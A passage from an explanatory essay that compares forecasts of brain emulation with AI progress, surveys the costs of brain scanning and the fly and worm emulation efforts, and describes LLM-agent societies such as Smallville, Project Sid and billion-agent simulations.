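| "Non Serviam" | 1971 | Simulated people | Scientific experiments |
| *Permutation City* | 1994 | Uploads | Life after death |
| *Crystal Nights* | 2008 | Evolved creatures, who then make themselves superintelligent | To gain powerful allies |
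| *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* | 2010 | Simulated creatures | Pets |
| "Lena" | 2021 | Uploads | Research and cheap labour |
| *Pantheon* | 2022–2023 | Uploads, then other digital minds | Cheap labour, and later to bring back the dead |

In four of the eight works, simulated beings come before both uploads and superintelligence. In all four, the builders are happy with newly invented beings. The eight are a selection of well-known works, so the proportion means little, but they show that writers had no agreed order.

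### Forecasts from computer hardware

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both estimated how much computing a brain does, worked out when affordable computers would match it if past trends continued, and expected machine intelligence to follow.

In a 1997 essay, Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take 10^14 operations per second, and he expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. They did, as that much computing cost about $1,700 at the H100's 2022 price. Moravec expected robots to match human intelligence by about 2040. His book *Mind Children* (1988) describes a robot surgeon uploading a patient by removing the brain layer by layer while a computer takes over the work of each layer. Uploading people this way therefore requires very capable robots first. He put detailed simulations of people last. In "Pigs in Cyberspace" (1992), he suggested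 that the immensely powerful minds descended from our robots would re-create human history in their thoughts many times, so we are probably living in one of the re-creations. Bostrom made a similar argument more carefully in 2003.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that by around 2020, a thousand dollars would buy 10^16 operations per second, enough to match the brain's abilities. By 2029, a machine would pass the Turing test by conversing like a human. Uploading would work by the end of the 2030s, and by 2045 machine intelligence would vastly exceed that of all humans. He thought that uploading a particular person would take about 10^19 operations per second, a thousand times more than matching human abilities in general, which is one reason for AI to come first.

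Kurzweil was much too optimistic about the price of computing power, because 10^16 operations per second on H100s cost about $170,000 in 2022. He was closer on the date of AI, and if anything too cautious, since Belkin counts AI that can pass the Turing test as having already arrived. But Kurzweil expected engineers to learn how to build it from increasingly detailed brain scans, which have contributed very little to language models.

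So far, events have favoured Moravec and Kurzweil over the obvious objection to forecasts like theirs. The objection, which Egan gives to Dehghani, is that you can have a faster computer without knowing what program to run on it. As Belkin points out, developers produced today's AI with nearly the same methods they had in 2000, but on a far larger scale. Speed was not sufficient, because the models also needed a huge amount of text to learn from, which neither forecast had emphasised. But developers needed much less new insight than most researchers had expected.

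### Copying a mind or designing one

The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known case for uploads coming first, in an essay called "If Uploads Come First" (1994) and then in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). He compares a brain to old software that nobody understands. If you want to run such software on a new computer, you don't have to work out what every line does. You can write an emulator, a program that imitates the old machine, and run the software on that unchanged. In the same way, someone who wanted to emulate a brain would need three things:

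1. A scan detailed enough to show which cells are where and how they connect.
2. A model of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones.
3. A computer big enough to run all the cell models together.

None of these requires a theory of how people think, but designing a mind from scratch would, and Hanson thought such a design was a long way off. He asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the past twenty years. They typically said 5–10% of the way and saw no sign of acceleration. At that rate, going all the way to human-level ability would take two to four centuries, while he expected emulation within about a century.

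The weak point is the assumption that progress would continue at the same rate. Researchers who had covered 5% of the distance in twenty years might be about to change methods, and many were. Hanson also considered copying a brain and designing a mind, but left out training one. Developers of language models don't understand how their models think, just as Hanson's emulators wouldn't understand the brain, but the developers didn't need a brain scan. In a sense he was right that copying would be easier than designing, but developers copied human writing, which was already on the internet and much easier to get than a map of somebody's neurons.

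In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expected AI to arrive before brain emulation. One reason was that emulation depended on several difficult technologies that nobody had developed yet, so it could not arrive within the next fifteen years or so. AI could, though this was unlikely, because somebody might find the right idea at any time and program it on an ordinary computer. AI might still take longer than emulation, but if either came soon, it would be AI. Bostrom also thought that research towards emulation could produce AI first, because scientists who had worked out part of how the brain learns could use this in a machine before they were able to copy a whole brain.

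His first reason has held up well, although the hardware turned out to be a data centre rather than an ordinary computer. There is little evidence for the second, because language models arrived before emulation research had advanced far enough to contribute much.

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 online discussion of these chapters, gives an idea of how divided experts were. It reports a survey in which Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked researchers to choose one or more approaches that might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. None of the respondents from a list of the hundred most cited AI researchers chose brain emulation, but 46% of those who attended conferences on AGI did. The sceptics may have known more about AI than about neuroscience, but they were right about the order.

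One participant in the discussion came close to predicting how the first widely capable AI would be trained. Bostrom had concluded that repeating evolution on a computer would take too much computing to be feasible for at least a century. The participant estimated that $500 billion would buy too little computing by ten to twenty orders of magnitude, but listed ways to shrink the gap. The biggest was gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, which the participant thought might save ten orders of magnitude by itself. Evolution relies on random changes that are tested by whether the animal does better, whereas gradient descent calculates how to adjust every connection in the network at once to reduce the error. Developers did use gradient descent to train the first widely capable AI, although they trained it on text rather than training creatures in a simulated world.

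Even though AI is ahead, Hanson's argument still implies that emulation could arrive suddenly. Another participant pointed out that technology usually improves gradually because people have to invent each part, whereas emulation would in effect copy a finished design. A scan that is nearly good enough might be of little use, while a slightly better one might yield a working mind. Bostrom noted that the order in which scanning, modelling and hardware become ready affects how much warning we would get. If hardware came last, the first emulations would be slow and expensive. If hardware is already plentiful, as it may well be now, a great many copies could follow the first working emulation.

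### Would anyone employ an emulation?

Hanson's book is mainly about the economy that would follow, in which employers make many copies of a small number of unusually productive people and the copies do nearly all the work. Mark Bahner, a reader commenting on Econlib (2016) below a review by Hanson's fellow economist Bryan Caplan, objected that this would rarely be the cheapest way to get a job done. Bahner, who admitted that he hadn't read the book, argued that an emulated person would immediately demand to be treated like other people, including being paid the minimum wage. He thought an employer would do better to buy software without feelings, and that nobody would emulate the world's best taxi driver to run a self-driving car.

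Caplan's own objection was that employers would copy the most robot-like people and treat them as slaves, which he thought would make at least 90% of Hanson's details wrong. When Hanson asked him to rank the book against what tenured social scientists would have written, Caplan put it at the 20th percentile for accuracy and the 99th for the number of forecasts.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that emulations arrive while AI still can't do most jobs, which answers Bahner's objection. An emulated taxi driver then competes with a human driver, not a self-driving car. Hanson also assumes that governments regulate lightly and that employers can copy willing workers without limit, so wages fall almost to the cost of running the hardware.

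How low that is depends on how much computation a brain is estimated to need. If an H100 lasts four years of continuous use and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an emulation that needs 10^15 FLOP/s costs about 50 cents an hour, and one that needs 10^19 FLOP/s costs over $5,000. At 50 cents an hour, emulations would undercut human workers almost everywhere and even compete with language-model characters. A language-model character costs between $1.50 and $7.50 an hour if it produces text nonstop, though it does so at about ten times the speed of human speech.

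The order of arrival is the bigger problem for Hanson. His reply to Bahner works only if emulations arrive before equally capable AI, but AI can already do many of the jobs he had in mind for emulations. If emulation arrived in the 2030s, an emulated person would have to compete for work with software that is already widely used and doesn't need a virtual home, rest or a reason to cooperate.

### From AI to digital people

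Holden Karnofsky took a good deal from Hanson but reversed the order, with AI coming first and helping to build emulations. His Cold Takes post *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* says that *The Age of Em* inspired much of the piece, but that the book is too specific in many places and its world probably won't have much in common with a real one full of digital people. By "digital people" Karnofsky mainly means conscious simulations of particular people in virtual environments. He argues that advances in AI this century could quickly lead to them or to something equally significant, because AI that can do scientific research by itself could speed up every other technology, including whatever is needed to simulate a person.

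If AI is already doing the research, digital people are less necessary as workers. Karnofsky's list of what they would change begins with productivity, but several other items don't depend on cheap labour. A person could make copies of themselves to find out how different choices would turn out, applying Fuller's market research to their own life. Digital people could settle space more easily than we can, because they could live wherever a computer can run. They could also live in whatever world they or its owner liked, and Karnofsky worries that an owner could program a community to reset whenever its leaders or religion changed.

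The AI in this forecast has partly arrived, but digital people have not. This doesn't count for much against Karnofsky yet, since his forecast was about what would happen once AI could do most scientific research without people. His claim that digital people would follow "quickly" is still untested, and AI might speed up computer science much more than it speeds up experiments on brains.

### The road not taken

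Belkin writes that in about 2000, uploads and AI that could pass the Turing test seemed equally remote, and a sensible person would have bet against seeing either. If anything, uploading had the clearer plan, which was to map the brain of a worm, then a fly, a fish, a mouse and finally a human. AI needed several conceptual breakthroughs that nobody could schedule. A quarter of a century later, researchers have mapped the fly's brain, which has 140,000 neurons, while AI translates, writes reports and develops software. AI already does many of the tasks in "Lena" at least as well as Miguel's copies do.

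Belkin concludes that there will probably never be economic demand for the abilities of simulated human brains. Evolution shaped our brains for survival, and Belkin thinks using one to write code makes no more sense than using one to do long division. If so, forced labour by uploads would never happen, because it would be obsolete before it became possible.

This seems right about most office work, but it covers only labour. The billionaires in *Permutation City* pay to become Copies, and people who want to survive, or to get back someone who has died, would have the same reason to pay however good AI became. Some demand of this kind already exists. Companies use language models to sell something much like AfterLife, a service in *Crystal Nights* that interviews dying clients and builds avatars of them for their relatives to talk to. Neither involves a brain scan, so cheap imitations could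 reduce the demand for emulation here too, but they would not satisfy a customer who wants to wake up inside the computer.

Willison (2023) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth on a different gap in the fiction. Knuth finds it fascinating that novelists wrote for decades about what might follow superintelligence, while as far as he knew none of them had realised that, before it arrived, millions of people would almost surely be able to use machines that were, say, 0.01% intelligent, at practically no cost.

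Knuth exaggerates a little. Chiang's digients are weak, commercial and popular for a while, though they are a product for enthusiasts. One of Cliff's other rivals in *Crystal Nights* owns a search engine that can "understand" text, audio and video, but Cliff dismisses it as just a way to make money. None of these writers imagined that villagers like Smallville's would come from a general-purpose chatbot that much of the public was already using for homework and emails.

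## Will brain emulation arrive before superintelligence?

Brain emulation probably won't arrive before superintelligence unless something stops AI development for a long time. To emulate a human brain, researchers need to scan it to find which neurons connect to which and how strongly, and work out the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change with experience. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong memo, calls these tasks scanning and functionalisation. A scan without the rules would be like a saved game without the program that runs it. Researchers haven't finished either task even for a mouse.

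### Scanning a brain

A human brain has 86 billion neurons and about 170 trillion synapses. It takes roughly 100 bits to record which neurons a synapse joins, where it sits, and its type and strength. The whole wiring diagram therefore comes to 1.7 × 10^16 bits, or about two petabytes, which would fit on about a hundred 20-terabyte hard drives. The settings of the individual neurons add less than 1%.

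Extracting this information is much harder than storing it. The images have to show details of about 15 nanometres throughout the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that they would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, about a million times as much as the wiring diagram. Both leading methods also require the person to die first, because technicians preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it up and image the pieces.

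Electron microscopes can easily resolve a synapse, but the tissue must be in slices about 30 nanometres thick, and the work is slow. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2025), an essay by the researcher who led the State of Brain Emulation Report, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that twenty electron microscopes would need about five years to image a mouse brain. The memo gives a similar figure as if this had already been done, but no map of a mouse brain exists. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger.

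Expansion microscopy uses a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue to between 16 and 24 times its original width, so that synapses are visible under a light microscope. The best existing version takes six and a half hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. Other light microscopes work 56 times faster but are not yet sharp enough. If somebody could combine that speed with the necessary sharpness, expansion microscopy would become by far the cheaper method, according to djbinder's estimates.

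| Method | Microscope-years for one human brain | Rough cost of imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 190,000 | $100 billion |
| Expansion microscopy today | 900,000 | No estimate |
| Expansion microscopy with the faster optics | 16,000 | $4 billion |

Expansion microscopy can also show which proteins a synapse contains. Two synapses that look identical under an electron microscope can behave differently because they contain different receptor proteins. Antibodies that stick to particular proteins can reveal four to six kinds of protein in each round of imaging, and about twenty over several rounds. Each extra round adds time and cost.

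Each neuron then has to be traced through the images. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex, about a millionth of the brain, experts spent over three and a half hours per neuron correcting the tracing software's mistakes. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. Schons describes a newer AI tool, Google's PATHFINDER, that checks 67,200 cubic microns an hour, which would cut the total to about 18 billion hours. The non-profit E11 Bio has developed protein "barcodes" that make each neuron light up in its own colour.

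These advances have quickly lowered the estimates. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust expected a mouse connectome to cost $7–21 billion in proofreading alone and to take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks $100 million and five years could be enough. That would be less than $1.50 a neuron. Recent work on zebrafish larvae cost about $100 a neuron, so Schons's estimate still requires a large improvement on anything researchers have done.

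### Learning the rules

For decades, biophysicists have had well-tested equations for a neuron's immediate response to its inputs, which takes milliseconds. Learning is slower. Synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes to hours, and connections form and disappear over days to weeks. These slower processes depend on more of the cell's chemistry, including which genes are active and which proteins it is making.

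Changes in synapses are very hard to observe. To find out how a synapse changed during a week, a researcher would have to examine it twice, but the methods that show it in enough detail destroy it. Researchers can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but those neurons may not behave as they would in a brain.

Small errors in these rules could matter a great deal. Sedatives such as benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and so does lack of sleep. But people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. djbinder therefore expects an emulation with slightly wrong rules to remain coherent but drift away from the original person, much as someone might under the long-term influence of a drug.

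Most existing brain models leave out lasting change. An emulation built this way would be "frozen", with its connections fixed at the strengths they had when the brain was scanned. It could perhaps follow a sentence, since ongoing activity can hold information for a short time, but it couldn't learn a name or remember the conversation the next day. The memo suggests that its behaviour might stay plausible for seconds or minutes. That could be useful in an experiment, but not to someone hoping to live on as an emulation after death.

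To find the rules, researchers could grow many human neurons, stimulate each in a known way, kill it after a set time and examine its chemistry. djbinder estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many are needed. The human brain has between a hundred and a thousand types of neuron, and no one has worked out the full rules for any of them. But researchers would pay most of this cost only once, because people probably differ much more in their wiring than in their rules.

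It is also unclear how much chemistry an emulation has to include. Sandberg and Bostrom polled participants at the workshop behind their 2008 roadmap, and most guessed that the necessary detail lay between the firing of neurons and the chemistry inside them. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list this as a central unresolved question.

### What the worm and fly models can do

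The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its connectome in 1986, but nobody has emulated it faithfully. The most advanced model, BAAIWorm, moves through a simulated environment much as a worm does, but its connections are fixed and it does not represent any particular worm. A connectome alone does not show how strongly a neuron responds to its inputs, or even whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron. Researchers can't easily fill these gaps because they can record only about half of the worm's neurons at once.

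Researchers have had more success with the fruit fly. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a working model from its connectome in which each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires if the total passes a threshold. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons a fly needs to start feeding.

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, connected this model to a simulated body. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains the loop, which repeats every 15 milliseconds:

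1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The activity spreads through about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections.
3. The software reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. For example, two of them control steering and another controls walking speed.
4. Separate programs turn these commands into movements, which change what the fly senses next.

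The simulated fly follows a trail of taste towards some banana, stops to groom when virtual dust builds up on it, and then eats. The connectome influences when the fly turns, grooms and feeds, but programs trained to imitate real flies control how its legs move. Eon's team used only a few of the more than 1,000 command neurons, and chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The model also has a visual system, but Eon calls its signals somewhat "decorative" because they barely affect behaviour. Hormones and learning are largely missing.

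Eon's leaders made bolder claims. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports that co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called the company's fly simulation the first embodied whole brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours. According to Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, chief executive Michael Andregg seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fly. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, said in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded* that he had warned the company not to announce this without very good evidence.

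*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* lists some of the missing evidence, including a model of the nerve cord, roughly a fly's equivalent of the spinal cord. Another missing item was any sign of the patch of activity that moves around a ring of neurons in a real fly's brain and tracks which way the fly is facing. Trained programs stand in for the nerve cord, according to Eon's account, which does not report finding the moving patch.

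Neuroscientists at the University of Washington illustrated this criticism in *The digital sphinx* by connecting a model of a worm's brain to the body of a fly. They linked the two with an artificial neural network, which they trained by trial and error until the fly walked. Since worms have no legs, a realistic walk is poor evidence that the brain model behind it is right.

Eon's fly is not exactly comparable, because Eon set the links between brain and body by hand instead of training them. Reviewers at the journal eLife also wanted the worm experiment repeated with a shuffled or random brain, to find out whether the worm's wiring had contributed anything. One noted that worms crawl rhythmically, so their neurons may have supplied a rhythm useful for walking. A more informative test would be to change a neuron in the model and check whether a real fly reacts the same way to the same change.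 The best evidence for Eon's fly is of this kind. It comes from Shiu's 2024 predictions about feeding, which were made before the model had a body.

A newer connectome of a male fly includes the nerve cord and has 166,700 neurons, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). It should eventually let researchers replace some of the trained programs. Pinheiro's *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (2026) describes hobbyists' versions of the fly's nervous system that play video games and work as trading bots. The trading bots are another reminder that almost any network will produce some behaviour if someone connects it to the right outputs.

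### Mice and humans

Simulations of mammal brains have plenty of neurons but lack accurate wiring. In 2025 a team that included researchers from the Allen Institute, a neuroscience institute in Seattle, used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. No complete map of a mouse's cortex exists, so the team inferred much of the wiring from partial data. Their work shows that computers can run a model of this size, but the simulation can't contain the memories of any actual mouse.

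Computing power is not the main obstacle to simulating a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating the whole brain would need one to two terabytes of memory, which four to seven of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips could provide.

Researchers at Fudan University in China have simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. They used 14,000 chips, and the model ran at 1/120th of normal speed, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which can't show individual neurons, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. By the 2008 roadmap's definitions, the result is much closer to a simulation than an emulation.

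*Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that Stanford University is planning a different kind of model, an AI trained on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging that the university will collect from roughly 100 people over five years. The project uses MRI and magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Even if each MRI measurement covered a cube only a tenth of a millimetre wide, it would average over about 70 neurons and 140,000 synapses. A model trained on such data might predict how a person's brain responds to a picture, but many different wiring diagrams would fit the same measurements.

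IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains* (2026) describes a digital twin as a re-creation of a single brain that can learn and adapt like the original. Such a twin would be an emulation with working rules for learning, and nobody has built one even for a worm.

### When the builders expect to finish

Schons has given the most specific forecast by someone in the field. If researchers first succeed with a brain of fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. But he says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer. So a human emulation might arrive at almost any time in the second half of the century. The Allen Institute's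 *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts a human brain simulation a few decades away.

AI could speed this up, but Schons doubts that it would speed up every part. The work has dozens of interdependent steps, and many involve handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows. Much of the necessary skill also comes from years in a laboratory.

djbinder reads Schons as forecasting only a frozen emulation of a generic brain. That seems too harsh, because Schons says any viable emulation must include changes in wiring, and he hopes for one that behaves indistinguishably from a real brain. But the 2025 report's estimates of computing power leave out long-term learning, which is the hardest part, so his dates may not fully allow for it.

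### From AGI to the first human emulation

The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, well before Schons's date for a human emulation. The memo therefore considers how quickly AI could finish the job if AGI arrived tomorrow. It assumes that superintelligent AI soon takes over the analysis and the design of experiments, which leaves mostly the physical work:

1. **Working out the rules takes 3–12 months.** Neurons need one to three months to mature in the laboratory, and researchers need at least one batch to derive the rules and another to check them.
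2. **Testing on mice takes 2–4 months.** Somebody has to scan at least one mouse, emulate it and compare its behaviour with that of real mice. If the scan missed an important protein, they have to start again with another mouse.
3. **Scanning a human takes 2–4 months.** This requires an enormous number of microscopes working in parallel.

These steps add up to between 7 and 20 months. djbinder calls six months very optimistic and thinks more than a year is more realistic.

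These dates assume help from superintelligence, so they can't show that emulation would arrive first. Emulation could still come between AGI and superintelligence if the gap between them is long. Under Genewein and colleagues' strict definition, which requires a superintelligence to beat tens of thousands of experts, the gap could be several years. AGI-level researchers might then finish a human emulation before superintelligence arrives, though they would probably need longer than the time given in the memo.

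### What an emulation would cost to run

The first emulated people would be extremely expensive. The memo starts from the 2025 report's figure of 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s for a fairly detailed model of the brain, which would take about 7,000 H100 chips running at peak speed. But an H100 reaches that speed only when it multiplies large, regular grids of low-precision numbers, as it does for a language model. A brain model sends signals to synapses scattered across memory, which makes the usable speed about thirty times lower and raises the number of chips to 209,000.

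djbinder estimates that a brain emulation would need 10 to 50 times less computation if it updated a synapse only when a signal reached it. The standard method updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, although a typical neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second.

Memory then becomes the bottleneck, because the computer must store the state of every synapse, even inactive ones. This takes between one and 3.5 petabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, it would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. It could run at up to about five times the speed of a living brain.

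The lower figure is doubtful because it depends on deleting most of the weakest synapses, and nobody has tested whether the result would be the same person. But newer chips have more memory. A Blackwell Ultra holds 288 gigabytes, so about 12,000 of them could store the full 3.5 petabytes.

The memo's central estimate is that an emulation would use 20,000 H100s and cost $40,000 an hour to run. An hour of its work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour from a senior office worker paid $200 an hour, depending on how fast the emulation runs. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could run only about 1,000 emulations at once. Robin Hanson's economy of copied workers would require much cheaper hardware.

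Builders of a brain emulation might train a smaller neural network to imitate it, as AI developers often do with large models. djbinder thinks the smaller network could probably reproduce the next few seconds of somebody's behaviour, but is much less confident that it could reproduce how their beliefs and memories would develop over years. The smaller network might also be too different from the original to count as an emulation.

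### Where the memo could be wrong

djbinder argues that even a superintelligence probably couldn't find a fundamentally better way to scan a brain, but admits to not having tried very hard to think of one. The argument is fairly convincing for living brains. The best MRI is thousands of times too coarse, and microscopes that look into living tissue reach only about a millimetre deep because the tissue scatters light. It is weaker for dead brains. The memo's own estimate for expansion microscopy falls from 900,000 microscope-years to 16,000 just by combining two existing techniques, and an AI might find other combinations.

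X-rays are one candidate for scanning brains, since they can already show details smaller than 40 nanometres in unsliced tissue. At present they work only on tiny samples, and scanning a human brain would take millions of years. Barcoding has progressed faster. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work*, Anders Sandberg and others discussed it as a possible blocker for a rapid uploading plan, and E11 Bio has since made it work in brain tissue.

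A better scanner would help a lot before AGI, when money is short, but only a little afterwards, because the human scan takes only two to four months of the schedule. Even if the scan were instant, the work on rules and the tests on mice would still have to be done.

Those tests are probably the weakest part of the schedule. Nobody can check in two months whether an emulated mouse still behaves like a mouse after a year, unless the emulation runs much faster than a living mouse and there are older mice to compare it with. The problem is far worse for a human who hopes to live for decades as an emulation. The schedule also requires about 64,000 microscopes to scan a brain in three months, but the world makes only a few hundred suitable ones a year. Somebody would have to order them before knowing which proteins they needed to detect. A year looks more like the shortest plausible delay than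 a typical one.

Some of the supporting calculations also need checking, since djbinder left the appendices mostly to Anthropic's AI model Claude. A one-millimetre block of brain that expands sixteenfold becomes 1.6 centimetres wide, but one calculation gives 16 centimetres. As a result, it has a laboratory holding 25 to 30 cubic metres of gel at a time, when the correct figure is about 27 litres. This mistake makes scanning look harder than it is, though it doesn't affect the schedule much.

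The memo's other important assumption is that brain emulation will get little funding before AGI. Fewer than 500 people work directly on it, and djbinder puts its funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. Schons estimates that a human emulation would cost tens of billions, which is only a few per cent of what Epoch AI expects companies to spend on AI chips and data centres in 2026. According to the memo, spending on the scale of AI would bring emulation forward but is unlikely.

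Human brain emulation before superintelligence might be a little less unlikely than djbinder thinks, because some people would pay to survive death. The billionaire Mark Stevens and his wife Mary are already paying for much of Stanford's project, although it images living people and won't preserve anybody. But a field of 500 people can't quickly absorb billions in funding. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which started in 2013 with about €1 billion for a decade, produced useful tools and data, but several of its goals proved harder than its founders expected. If AGI is less than ten years away, a surge of money now would probably speed up mouse emulation more than human emulation.

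The memo has drawn little debate. One commenter on LessWrong agreed that emulation is a bad investment for anyone worried about AGI, and remarked that almost nobody was reading the post. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues, much as Bostrom does, that partial progress towards emulation would help AI developers first. djbinder thinks this effect is tiny, and estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day. In either case, emulation research does little to help emulation overtake AI.

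Emulation could still come first if governments stopped AI development for long enough. A halt that began now would have to last more than twenty years to reach Schons's date, but a year or two might be enough if governments stopped development just after AGI and let the existing systems work on emulation.

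## Do today's worlds of AI agents already count?

Today's worlds of AI agents count as detailed simulations in the broad sense, which only requires an inhabitant that perceives, reasons and acts. AI researchers filled virtual towns with characters that weren't copied from anyone's brain while neuroscientists were still mapping the brains of flies. These characters aren't accurate copies of people, though, and those in the most populous simulations have almost nothing to do. Their intelligence is harder to judge, because a language model can produce sensible behaviour without working much like a human mind.

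### A day in Smallville

When Park and colleagues built Smallville in 2023, they found that a character with memories still needed a plan. If the software just described a character named Klaus and the time of day, then asked the language model what he should do next, he ate lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00. Lunch was a plausible activity at all three times, and the software didn't simulate hunger.

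With planning, 13 February went like this for Eddy Lin, the music student:

1. The software gave the model a description of Eddy and a summary of his previous day, and asked for a plan in broad strokes. The model had him get up at 8:00, go to classes at 10:00, compose from 1:00 to 5:00, eat dinner at 5:30 and go to bed by 11:00.
2. The model split each part into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. At 4:00 Eddy would have a snack, and at 4:05 he would take a short walk.
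3. The software listed the places Eddy knew about, and the model chose his family's house and then its garden. An ordinary game algorithm walked his figure there.
4. At 4:56 Eddy's father John, home early from the pharmacy, saw him walking. The software searched John's memories, found that Eddy likes to walk when he is thinking about music, and asked the model whether John should react.
5. The model had John ask how the composition was going. The software then searched Eddy's memories in the same way, and Eddy answered that walking helped him clear his head.
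6. The conversation went into both characters' memories, and the model rewrote John's plan for the rest of the day.

The language model also ran part of the world. When Isabella made an espresso, the software used the model to predict what would happen to the coffee machine, and changed the machine's status from "off" to "brewing coffee".

Park and colleagues then interviewed the characters. A hundred people ranked the answers by how believable they were, comparing the full software with three versions that lacked parts of the memory and with crowdworkers who had each watched a replay of one character's life and answered in its voice. The full software ranked first of the five and the crowdworkers fourth. The crowdworkers weren't experts, and a believable answer need not be intelligent, but each part of the memory clearly made the answers more believable.

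After two game days, twelve other characters had heard about Isabella's party, and the share of pairs who knew each other had risen from 17% to 74%. Seven of the twelve didn't go to the party. Three had an excuse; the painter Rajiv, for example, was busy with a show. The other four said they were interested but had never planned to go.

The characters' mistakes show that their behaviour came from the model, whose knowledge and habits kept overriding the facts of Smallville. Some walked into an occupied one-person dormitory bathroom, because real dormitory bathrooms often have room for several people. Yuriko said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *The Wealth of Nations*. Isabella hardly ever turned down a suggestion for her party, which Park and colleagues suspected came from the model's training to be helpful.

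### Larger populations, smaller lives

The company Altera tried a larger society in the video game Minecraft, described in *Project Sid* (2024). Each character has about ten modules that run at the same time, so it can respond to danger while still planning. But the modules can conflict. A character might promise somebody a pickaxe through its speech module while its action module sends it off exploring. Altera therefore had one module make the main decisions and pass them to the others.

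In one experiment, Altera gave thirty characters with identical personalities the same goal of creating an efficient village. Within twenty minutes the characters had taken up roles such as farmer, miner and guard, which they mostly kept. When Altera removed the module that tracks what other characters are doing and feeling, they did not specialise.

Another experiment tested whether the characters followed laws. Twenty-five taxpayers put about 20% of their belongings into a community chest, as the law required. After three anti-tax campaigners influenced a vote, the rate fell to between 5% and 10%, and the taxpayers paid 9%. When Altera kept the law fixed whatever the characters said about it, payments didn't change. This is good evidence that the law itself affected how much they paid.

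The evidence on religion is weaker. Altera placed twenty priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion with a Flying Spaghetti Monster, in a society of 500. The number of converts was still rising after two hours, but Altera counted anyone who mentioned "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a convert, so the total could include villagers who talked about the religion without believing in it. Altera also ran societies of over 1,000, but the Minecraft server couldn't keep up and some characters sometimes stopped responding.

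*Project Sid* impressed neuroscientists. The Transmitter's *'Digital humans' in a virtual world* (2025) recounts that a crowd surrounded Altera's Robert Yang after a talk and that the work seemed to be a serious route to AGI. Altera acknowledged that its characters could not show how a society first invents democracy or money, because the language model had already learned about both from human writing. The same limitation applies to every society built on such models.

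Later projects simulated many more inhabitants by simplifying them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes OASIS, which supports up to a million characters, but not all of them are active at once and not every action involves a language model. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) simulated a billion. Each agent had one of 10,000 profiles drawn from a survey, so about 100,000 agents shared each profile. An agent agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral about a single statement, and could change its opinion after contact with a more influential agent. A small neural network, trained to imitate a language model's answers, replaced most of the calls to the language model.

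In one run, half of the influential agents started out believing that the Earth is flat and the other half were neutral, but the population still moved towards disagreeing with the claim. This probably reflects what the language model had learned about the Earth more than how a real society would respond to such leaders.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *S²-MAS*, assembled 500 million synthetic household profiles and used 12 million of them. Each household decided whether to postpone a purchase or borrow money for it, once under each of two conditions, and an accounting program then calculated the consequences over twelve months. The 24 million decisions took four hours on 14 chips, which is less than a hundredth of a second of chip time per decision. The model picks from a list of options and writes no text. On real survey questions about money, it was right 74.6% of the time, compared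 with 71.8% for always giving the most common answer.

| Simulation | Inhabitants | What each one does | Length of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville (2023) | 25 | Plans its day, talks, remembers | 2 game days |
| Project Sid (2024) | 500 | Gathers materials, talks, travels | Over 2 hours |
| Light Society, by Guan and colleagues (2025) | 1 billion | Holds one of three opinions | 100 rounds |
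| Emergence World (2026) | 10 in each town | Earns a living, steals, votes | 15 days |
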